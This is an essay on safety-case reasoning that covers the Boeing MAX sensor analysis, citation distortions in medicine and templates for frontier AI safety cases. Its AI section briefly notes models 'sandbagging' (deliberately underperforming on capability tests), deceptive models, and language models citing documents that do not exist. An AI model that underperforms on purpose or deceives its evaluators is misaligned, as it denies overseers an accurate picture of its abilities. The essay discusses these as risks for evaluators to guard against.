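Boeing's analysis of the MAX's sensors contained a reasoning mistake that is easy to miss. The engineers examined a worst case in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. They had already classed this case as catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when they added MCAS. But a worst case covers milder ones only if severity is all that matters, and likelihood matters too. One sensor is much more likely to fail alone than two are to fail together, and with MCAS, a single false reading could become dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded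 that the worst-case analysis was inadequate for identifying the hazards of single failures.

In a graph, this might have looked respectable. One box would have stated that engineers had analysed the worst combination of sensor failures, and a line would have led from it to the claim that they had dealt with sensor failures. The analysis and its classification could both be correct even if the line between the boxes was not justified.

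Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to justify these lines more strictly. In many safety cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them more plausible, which logicians call an inductive step. Bloomfield and Rushby want as many steps as possible to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be too. This usually requires an extra claim, called a "side condition", to close the gap. For the sensors, the side condition would have been that no milder failure was likely enough, and harmful enough, to matter. Someone would then have had to find evidence for it, and might have discovered that MCAS had made it false.

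Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a case, and to record how they dealt with each one. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the engineers tested the pump only with a fresh battery. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital's record of an overdose. They suggest that authors also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Leveson asked for something similar after the Nimrod, but she wanted engineers to start from the danger, while Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the safety case.

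Every side condition adds a box that needs its own evidence, so a more rigorous graph is usually larger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that rigour has to be reconciled with concise communication. They propose that engineers develop general arguments, such as a theory of what makes testing sound, outside the safety case and review them once. That would make each graph smaller but move part of the argument into another document. The FAA's experience with the MAX suggests that reviewers need to have that document and know what it assumes.

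### Do people trust what they cannot follow?

A reviewer who gets lost in a long argument could reject it, ask for a simpler one or assume that its authors know what they are doing. An experiment by the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson, published in 2012, suggests that some readers tend to make that assumption. He recruited 200 people online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had altered one of the two abstracts by adding a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in the new context.

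Readers tended to rate the abstract with the meaningless equation higher. Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

This makes the result less worrying for engineers who review other engineers' work, and more worrying for the people who make the final decision, because a minister, or everyone on a company board, may well lack a technical degree. Still, rating an abstract is very different from approving an aircraft. Eriksson's readers had nothing at stake and nobody to ask, and he tested a single sentence of false mathematics rather than a long argument that might be correct. An engineer who ignores a stray equation might still defer to an argument graph with 400 boxes from an unfamiliar speciality.

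Diagrams may impress people in the same way, or they may help them understand. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using pictures rather than text, as far as possible, to tell executives how much confidence a safety case deserves, because they may have a limited technical background. This seems sensible if the picture makes the main doubts easy to see, but replacing a report with a picture does not help executives who can question neither.

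There seems to be no published experiment on how large a graph can become before reviewers stop finding the errors in it, and controlled comparisons between graphs and prose are hard to find. Wilson and colleagues reasonably predicted that graphs would make assessment simpler. Researchers could test this too by planting known hazards in versions of a safety case with 20, 100 and 400 boxes and in one written as prose. For now, the case against large graphs is a strong suspicion based on rough calculations of reviewers' time and on examples like the MAX, where the FAA was reading ordinary engineering documents rather than argument graphs. Graphs could stop helping at 50 boxes or at 5,000.

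### How small doubts add up

Even a reviewer who understands every box may be too confident in the whole. Suppose that a safety case depends on 20 claims, that all of them must hold, and that the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of some tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all 20 hold is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Claims about one system are rarely independent. A careless test team could make several of them false at once, in which case the doubts overlap and the chance that everything holds is higher. If all 20 claims would fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is 95%. At the other extreme, each claim could fail in circumstances where the other 19 hold. Twenty separate doubts of 5% add up to 100%, so at least one claim would always be false. In general,

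1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ chance that all the claims hold ≤ confidence in the weakest claim,

with zero as the minimum if the sum of the doubts exceeds 1. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of 20 claims, and knows nothing about how they are related, can therefore conclude only that the chance is somewhere between 0% and 95%.

A figure of 36% would mean that the argument probably contains at least one false claim, so the board would have less reason than it thought to believe the conclusion. It would not mean that the system is probably dangerous, because the infusion pump may still work perfectly even if its bench test is flawed.

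Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on a seven-component fragment of a safety case for an AI model. The case argues that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model would not make conventional attackers more capable and could not enable new kinds of attack. They found that one must be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the fragment's conclusion. They got the same figure whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts.

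The two methods agree here because the doubts are small. Multiplying 0.993 by itself seven times gives about 95.2%, and subtracting seven doubts of 0.7% from 100% gives 95.1%. With 20 claims at 95% each, the same methods give 36% and zero. Assuming independence therefore matters most for weak arguments, where it can make a poor result look better. To be 95% sure of 20 claims together, a reviewer would need roughly 99.75% confidence in each, or one wrong judgement in 400. Barrett and colleagues suspect that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events, and their fragment was only a small part of a safety case.

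They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each had a 36% chance of holding throughout, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one held. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same test data or the same assumption about attackers, which can easily happen with separate evaluations of one AI model.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a system look safer than it is. Engineers had classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the safety assessment met this limit by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. This allowed the system itself to fail as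 often as once in 10,000. But the panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure, which came from guidance on test flights, was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly, not for this kind of calculation.

The assumption about pilots had a similar weakness. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds an unwanted activation would move it by slightly more than one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a four-second response time, and the panel found no studies to support the response times in the FAA's guidance. Part of the four-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

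### Can anyone calculate confidence in a safety case?

Several researchers have proposed methods that attach a number to each box of an argument graph and calculate confidence in the top claim. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals and the evidence for them. The inventors of a method had usually offered an example in which it gave a believable answer, and had seldom tested it in a controlled experiment or on the history of real systems. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. (Holloway had also worked on the taxonomy of fallacies in 2006.)

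Sensible-looking rules for combining confidence can go wrong. Suppose a method averages the confidence in ten sub-claims, all of them necessary to the argument. If an engineer is 99% sure of nine and has found the tenth to be false, the average is still 89%, although the argument has failed.

Multiplying the numbers avoids this mistake, since one zero makes the whole product zero. But the result depends on how the author draws the graph. An author who states a claim in one box might give it 95%. If the same author splits the claim into five parts and gives each 95%, the product is 77%, even though the evidence has not changed. The author should be surer of each part than of the whole, but people do not reliably adjust their guesses this way. An author who wants a high score can merge boxes, which hides the detail the graph was supposed to show.

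Calculating confidence from an argument graph cannot account for a hazard that is missing from the graph. Boeing's engineers did not analyse the failure of a single sensor on an aircraft with MCAS, so a graph of their analysis would have omitted that failure, and doubt about it would not have lowered the calculated confidence. The confidence might even have risen as they added evidence about high-speed turns.

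People who still see a use for numbers have answers to some of this. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, the reasoning has to hold before anyone relies on a figure, so a high average cannot rescue an argument with a false step. They also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite, and one of the measures they describe is

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) ÷ (P(e|c) + P(e|not c)),

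where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e|not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. It is another way to express the ratio between the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems. A ratio of 10 gives about 0.82, and a ratio of 1 gives zero.

Their example is a "test oracle", which engineers use to decide whether software has passed a test. They have checked the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence a value of zero unless somebody can say more about the changes. That seems harsh, since the old check is presumably still some evidence about the requirements that stayed the same. But it is right to ask what changed in the case of the MAX, because Boeing reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to false sensor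 readings, without formally validating them for an aircraft with MCAS.

Although Bloomfield and Rushby use formulas, in most cases they prefer to rate evidence with terms such as "low" and "high" rather than put numbers on it. They also think it useful to try a range of probabilities to see what would change the conclusion. An engineer who does this may learn that the case depends almost entirely on one claim about pilots' reactions, and can then test that claim. This use of numbers holds up fairly well against Graydon and Holloway's criticism, because nobody has to believe the final figure.

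Barrett and colleagues go further and recommend that AI developers assess confidence in their safety cases with techniques of this kind, including calculation. They also want outsiders to look for flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They admit that credible figures are very difficult to obtain, but argue mainly that trying to obtain them improves the safety case, because it makes people consider each doubt and helps them decide which to tackle first. These benefits are plausible, but a company could get many of them by ranking its doubts without calculating anything. The calculation also produces a percentage, and a busy executive may remember that figure but forget the doubts behind it.

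To make the estimates less subjective, Barrett and colleagues adapt the Delphi method, replacing its panel of human experts with language models. In the original method, the experts make estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing each other's answers. Other people can repeat the procedure with language models, and may find the reasoning easier to see than that of human experts, which would help an outside reviewer. But repeating the procedure cannot show that the probabilities are right, since models with similar training may make the same mistake each time.

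Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster. If past records show that it was sunny on 19 of every 20 days when the forecaster predicted sun, we can be 95% confident in the next such forecast. To justify its own percentage this way, a developer of advanced AI would need a long record of similar safety cases and of how often their conclusions turned out to be false. Few developers have written even one such case, and nobody wants to build up a record by letting the most serious harms occur.

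## Claims that gain authority by being cited: a muscle disease theory, a letter on opioids and a hip implant

A reviewer who follows the citations for a claim in a safety case may find as little evidence as the single nail test provided for the 787's batteries. Medicine has some of the best-documented citation chains because medical papers are public and well indexed.

### A theory about a muscle disease

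Inclusion body myositis is a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein linked to brain damage in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles had stated this. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) investigated how the belief had spread.

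He focused on one part of the belief, that beta amyloid and the molecules the body makes it from are abnormally present in the patients' muscle fibres. He searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 766 papers that might mention these molecules in connection with muscle disease, of which 242 were relevant. He copied every statement on the question from each relevant paper, along with every citation supporting it. He then classified the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical and joined the papers into a network, with each citation as an arrow from one paper to another. A colleague checked what he had copied from 17% of the papers.

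Ten papers with experimental data mattered most. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

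Other authors rarely mentioned the unfavourable results. Of 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Greenberg calls this citation bias, which means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain it well, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. It never cited one of these two again, although it cited other papers with data on the subject 104 times.

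The second distortion he describes is amplification, in which citations multiply without new data. If ten papers cite one review, and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 chains from a later paper to an experiment. In the real network, 95% of chains passed through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 chains for the critical view.

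The third distortion, invention, presents as fact something that nobody has found. Researchers had suggested in one experimental paper that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this work and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Versions of this statement appeared in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers with nothing about the order of events. In another case, researchers had found none of the molecules in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation.

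The belief also helped researchers win funding. The US National Institutes of Health released nine funded grant proposals that relied on it, and Greenberg found citation bias or invention in eight of them.

He tested how much the omissions mattered by simulating a network in which authors who made the supportive claim also cited the equivalent critical work. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities, according to the kind of algorithm that search engines use to rank web pages. He studied only one belief, so his figures cannot show how common such distortions are, and other readers might classify some of the citations differently. He also did not test whether the claim is true. Researchers were still arguing about the disease in 2015, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*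 that inflammation comes first.

Most of the people who repeated the claim probably believed it. Researchers normally cite respected reviews they have read, and they seldom have a reason to keep writing about something that an experiment failed to find. Engineers can lose an awkward test result in the same way. If the next report leaves it out, everyone who relies on that report will leave it out too.

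### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic painkiller. Among those with no history of addiction, they found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

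Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, counted 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017. Other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11. Two reviewers independently judged how each article used the letter. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that people who take opioids for pain seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

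Four cases among 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000, but Porter and Jick did not say how long the patients had taken the drugs, how anyone had looked for addiction or what happened after the patients went home. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of the risk to somebody who takes opioids for a bad back for several years. Jick told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by CBS News, that the letter had no bearing on long-term use outside hospital. The same report quotes an author who had cited the letter and written that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

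Papers often cited the opioid letter directly, and it takes less than a minute to read. Some authors presumably copied the reference from another paper without looking it up, while others may have read the letter and overstated what it showed. The citation counts don't distinguish between these cases. In 2017, 37 years after publishing the letter, the journal added a note warning readers that it had been used uncritically.

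Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone had a profound effect on medical care. Their view seems more plausible, because drug companies were also promoting opioids. Citations rose after the painkiller OxyContin appeared in 1995, and in 2007 its manufacturer pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The marketing may have encouraged the citations as much as it benefited from them.

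The letter at least reported an observation. "Pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, is the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may be asking for more because doctors have undertreated their pain. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles discussing the idea by 2014. Only 18 of them added to it or questioned it, using anecdote or theory, and none tested it empirically.

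### A hip cleared by comparison

Many medical devices reach the American market through a formal version of the citation chain. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling a device, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Best Practices for Selecting Predicate Devices*. The manufacturer argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to products on sale before 1976, when Congress created the system.

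Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain to its end. The 1976 law sorted devices by risk, with toothbrushes in class I (low), infusion pumps in class II (moderate) and metal-on-metal hips in class III (high). Congress meant class III devices to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data, but it temporarily let them use the 510(k) route. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this exception. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the 510(k) route.

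In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip without a clinical study. DePuy had pointed to earlier devices with similar features, but no earlier device had combined them all. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The 737 MAX had a similar problem, because the danger came from combining an old sensor with new software.

The ASR XL's ancestry ran back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the hip's socket. It ended in three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, according to passages quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely than other hip patients to need another operation. No clinical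 trial had shown that the ASR XL itself was safe.

Two months after the clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace or repair the ASR XL unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed such a revision within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

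A finding of equivalence means only that a new device is no less safe than its predicate. If hip A is as safe as hip B, and B is as safe as C, a patient still needs to know whether C was safe. Small differences can also accumulate. If each new model could be 5% riskier than the last without a reviewer noticing, the tenth successor could be 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

There is a good case for some procedure of this kind. In 1976 many devices were already in use, and Congress needed a compromise that would let doctors keep using them. Most new models also differ little from old ones. If an infusion pump has worked well for ten years, its maker should not need a clinical trial to change the battery cover, and those ten years of use may reveal more than a small trial would. Trials are also slow. A trial with about 120 patients in each group would have had roughly an 80% chance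 of detecting the difference between revision rates of 13% and 3%, but the result would have taken five years.

This defence holds only if the change is small and the predicate has a good record. The ASR XL had a new combination of features and descended from devices with very poor records. Ardaugh and colleagues think a trial might have revealed the problem in much less than five years, since the high revision rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. Redberg wants randomised trials for all high-risk devices, and in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) she points out that even premarket approval does not always involve one.

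In May 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes. In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

The FDA has made less progress on the choice of predicates. When Ardaugh and colleagues wrote, a company could use as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it. In September 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, which recommends predicates without a design-related recall. The guidance would not be binding even in final form, and in early 2026 the FDA still listed it as "under construction". Companies can also ask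 the FDA about their choice of predicate before they apply. Under a draft agreement with industry, they could ask follow-up questions from the end of 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026). That would help a company that wants a good predicate, but the FDA would still clear devices by comparing them with earlier ones.

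### How often citations are wrong

These three cases were not picked at random and may not be typical. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives a more typical picture by combining 46 studies that compared some 32,000 quotations in medical papers with their sources. A "quotation" here is any statement backed by a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

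They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain an error (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these errors, or 8.0% of all quotations, are major, meaning that the source does not support the statement at all or that the author seriously misrepresents it. A typical minor error is to write "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes some secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a result that came from another paper.

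The same researchers had put the total at 25.4% ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Baethge and Jergas have since changed how they estimate the number of quotations when a study reports only the number of references, and the new method gave 17.0% for the old studies. The drop therefore does not mean that authors have become more careful. The researchers found no improvement since the 1980s, and a journal's prestige was only a weak guide to how accurate its quotations were.

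Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. There is also little firm evidence about how much harm the errors do. There seems to be no comparable figure for safety cases. People who write safety cases may know their sources better than medical researchers do, but they often cite internal reports that few outsiders can check. A language model that helps with the writing can also cite a document that does not exist.

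Errors add up along a chain of citations, as small doubts do in an argument graph. If each link independently had an 8% chance of containing a major error, a chain of five links would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

### How to audit a citation chain

A reviewer can audit an important claim in four steps:

1. Write down exactly what the authors claim, including the conditions under which it should hold.
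2. Follow every citation until it reaches root evidence, meaning a test, observation or analysis, or until the trail stops.
3. Compare each document with the one it cites, and mark the link as supporting, weaker than claimed, silent or contrary.
4. Count the distinct roots. Two reports of one test are one root.

Most citations of the opioid letter would count as weaker than claimed, because the letter supports a much narrower statement than the one it was cited for. Citations about the timing of amyloid deposits were silent when they led to papers containing nothing on the subject. A link is contrary if the source gives a reason to doubt the claim. Two people should mark the links separately, as in the opioid study. They will not always agree, but agreement was generally good in the studies of quotation errors that measured it.

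Suppose that the infusion pump has a valve that should stop the flow if the power fails. An engineer once closed a new valve 30 times, with water in the tube, and it shut within a second every time. Five later documents contain 12 citations that lead back to this test:

| Document | Claim about the valve | Sources cited, and the mark for each link |
|---|---|---|
| Design report | A new valve shut within a second in 30 trials with water | Test: supporting |
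| Hazard analysis | The valve always shuts within a second | Test: weaker than claimed. Design report: weaker than claimed |
| Reliability summary | The valve does not wear out in five years | Design report: silent. Hazard analysis: silent |
| Clinical assessment | The valve works with every drug on the ward | Design report: contrary, since it warns that thick fluids slow the valve. Hazard analysis: silent. Reliability summary: silent |
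| Safety case | The valve shuts within a second, with any drug, for five years | Design report: contrary. Hazard analysis, reliability summary and clinical assessment: each weaker than claimed, since each covers only part of the claim |

Of the twelve links, one supports the claim, five support only a weaker version, four don't address it and two contradict it. There is one root. Nobody has tested an old valve or a thick drug, though a board member who saw four documents cited for the valve in the safety case might think it had been thoroughly tested. Even for a new valve and water, 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The reviewer can ask the company to narrow its claim or to test worn valves with the thickest drug on the ward, which would probably take a few days.

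Software could help record and trace citations. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* is a vocabulary for recording citations in machine-readable form, and *Micropublications* proposes citing individual claims rather than whole papers, so that a reader can trace each claim to its data. Somebody still has to read the sources and judge whether they support the claims. The same audit would work on the citations in a Google DeepMind safety case, or on the survey behind a conclusion in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026.

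A reviewer who cannot check everything can start with the claims that the top claim depends on most, then check a sample of the rest. Baethge and Jergas recommend spot checks to editors, reviewers and readers. If 8% of citations contained a major error, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 57% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 92% of the time.

A reviewer who only follows citations can find only what somebody chose to cite. A reviewer who started from a typical paper on inclusion body myositis and followed every reference might never have reached the 28 patients who had no affected fibres. Greenberg found them because he searched the whole literature on the question. For the pump, the reviewer would need to search the company's complaint records and its test archive, including the tests that no later document mentions.

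## Templates and language models in writing and reviewing assurance documents

A reviewer who checks citations can test only the claims that someone chose to make. Template designers make part of that choice in advance by setting the questions, and the author only fills in the answers for a particular system. After the Nimrod disaster, Haddon-Cave complained of formats so mechanical that secretaries had completed them. A language model can now do the same work in minutes.

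The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published "sketches" and "templates" of safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues define a sketch as a best guess at the argument for one system, and a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in. They say they cannot yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable models).

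### What one template fixes

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, deal with the risk that an AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to raise this risk unacceptably, even without safeguards. The template sets out the argument as a CAE diagram, in four steps:

1. The developer lists ways in which the model could help an attacker. Each combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, somebody with technical skills but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones.
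2. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. Testers measure whether the model lifts the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. The developer shows that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

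| Part of the argument | What the template fixes | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Every attack is either conventional or novel | How the company will watch for novel attacks and respond |
| Ways to cause harm | An attacker, a method and a target | Which combinations to test, and why |
| Tasks | Each task has a pass mark for each level of attacker | The puzzles, the pass marks and the reasons for trusting them |
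| Test results | The results must support a claim about the model's abilities | The scores, and any independent review of them |
| Effort by the testers | Two possible failings, too little effort and sandbagging | Test records, results of extra training and outside audits |

The template from Goemans and colleagues has no blank for how much risk is acceptable. They leave that decision to someone outside the safety case, who must also weigh the benefits of AI. They avoid a numerical limit on risk too, because test scores cannot yet reliably show whether a model is below it.

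### What the author gains

An engineer without a template might report only that the model failed most of the puzzles. The template requires the engineer to find out how an unaided apprentice scores on those puzzles and why the puzzles resemble a real attack. Goemans and colleagues also supply defeaters that a company might prefer to leave out. One is that testers may choose tasks on which the model does badly, because the company wants to release it. Another is that the company has strong reasons not to withdraw a model from the market, even if its emergency plan calls for it.

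They argue that developers already rely on this sort of reasoning without writing it down, and that writing it down lets critics say which step they reject. Critics of their own template have done this by picking out a single numbered claim and explaining what is wrong with it.

Templates could also make safety cases easier to compare. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, observe in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They therefore sort claims, arguments and evidence into standard types and offer reusable templates built from them. They also envisage three software tools: a "builder" to help developers write a safety case, a "validator" to help a government body or accredited third party check it, and a "registry" to store the approved versions.

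The builder would update the safety case automatically after each round of design or testing. This would help companies that build products on another company's model, because the supplier may change the model without notice, leaving the old evidence to describe a system that no longer exists. But automatic updates could also keep a safety case looking current when nobody has considered what the change means. The validator carries a similar risk. Lee and colleagues want it to check completeness, consistency and whether safety controls still work. Software can easily confirm that a safety case has an entry under every heading, but finding out whether a control works usually means testing it.

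### Hazards without a blank

Goemans and colleagues designed their template around people who use AI to carry out attacks. They left attacks that an AI system carries out on its own to later research, because they considered them speculative in 2024. They also wanted more work on AI that makes attacks more frequent rather than more skilful. A developer could fill in the whole template without considering either risk.

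The template also leaves out decisions made during training, because it is for deciding whether to release a finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, consider this a basic fault in much of the work on AI safety cases. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and not just because it passed tests at the end. In their own example they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, but they cover only two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who copied the example as a template would therefore start with other dangers missing.

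Feakins and colleagues criticise claim C2.2, that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The evidence Goemans and colleagues give for it is that the developer will watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. They are right, because the evidence shows at most that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and react to it. A reviewer who checks only whether the claim has evidence listed under it would still approve it.

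Goemans and colleagues also assume without evidence, in three places, that a list is complete. The first assumption, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is harmless because they define novel attacks as those that are not conventional. The second is that test design depends only on choosing good tasks and good pass marks. Yet they mention what is arguably a third issue, that adding up scores from separate tasks may misrepresent what a model can do when it combines its skills. The third assumption is that testers can underestimate a model only through too little effort or through sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues mark these assumptions openly, and they regard completeness as perhaps the hardest problem for AI safety cases. But a developer who adopts the template also adopts its assumptions, and the reviewer sees no blank section to show that somebody should have asked whether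 anything was missing.

Developers can fill some of the template's blanks with evidence of good procedure. For example, to show that the testers tried hard enough, a company can cite the published testing guidelines it followed and an audit of its quality management. This is reasonable supporting evidence, but Buhl and colleagues do not accept it as a substitute for showing that the system is safe enough. A developer could complete much of the template with evidence of this kind and learn little about its model.

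Feakins and colleagues also reject a suggestion by Joshua Clymer and others that safety case arguments could become hard standards, because they think this would undo the flexibility of goal-based regulation. A compulsory template would indeed be prescriptive, much like a rule requiring a one-metre rail at the edge of a cliff.

### Does a template stop people thinking?

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) considered this question when they wrote templates for autonomous vehicles, in work funded by the British defence laboratory Dstl. At one extreme they described a legal template for a will, where somebody has already done all the thinking and the user supplies the details. At the other was a Microsoft Word template, which provides the standard parts so that the user can concentrate on the difficult ones. They wanted their own templates to be scaffolding, so they surrounded each diagram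 with a discussion of the problems and how to adapt it. One of their criteria was that a template should not stop its user from "thinking beyond the bare template".

In 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues were still checking the templates against this and other criteria, and reported that a wide audience had received them well. Approval is weak evidence on this point, because people may like a template because it saves them from thinking. They next planned to fill in the templates for a particular vehicle. That would show whether engineers can use the templates, but not what they would have thought of without them. A researcher could find out by asking two groups to assess the same vehicle, one with the templates and one without, and counting how many people in each group notice a hazard that the templates omit.

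Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that, to save space, they often leave side conditions out of their diagrams, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete. They warn that a real safety case would need these conditions. But an engineer in a hurry may copy the diagram without reading that warning.

They did try to build doubt into the templates. They held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters, and added tables of defeaters to the templates. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater on a separate form with fields for its rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and likelihood. It warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably doubts so easy to answer that answering them makes a safety case look stronger than it is. The most valuable entry is probably the reason for dismissing a doubt, since a reviewer can check it, but authors can fill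 in these forms without thinking, as they can any other form.

### Language models as authors

A language model removes much of the work of completing a template. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) turned templates derived from successful assurance cases into formal rules, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo generate new cases that followed those rules. The models could produce cases that fitted the templates, but they fell short of human experts, and Odu and colleagues recommended that people and models share the work.

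How much of the work to hand to a language model depends on what the work is for. In a set of slides, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, who also led the 2021 project, distinguishes between engineers who produce a good safety case because they struggled to understand the system and those who produce one despite struggling with long, awkward documents. Automating the document work saves effort with little loss, but automating the work of understanding the system could leave a company with a better document and engineers who understand less. For example, an engineer who writes the overdose section for an infusion pump may realise that nobody tested it with a nearly flat battery, but may miss this when editing a model's draft that says the tests covered "normal operating conditions".

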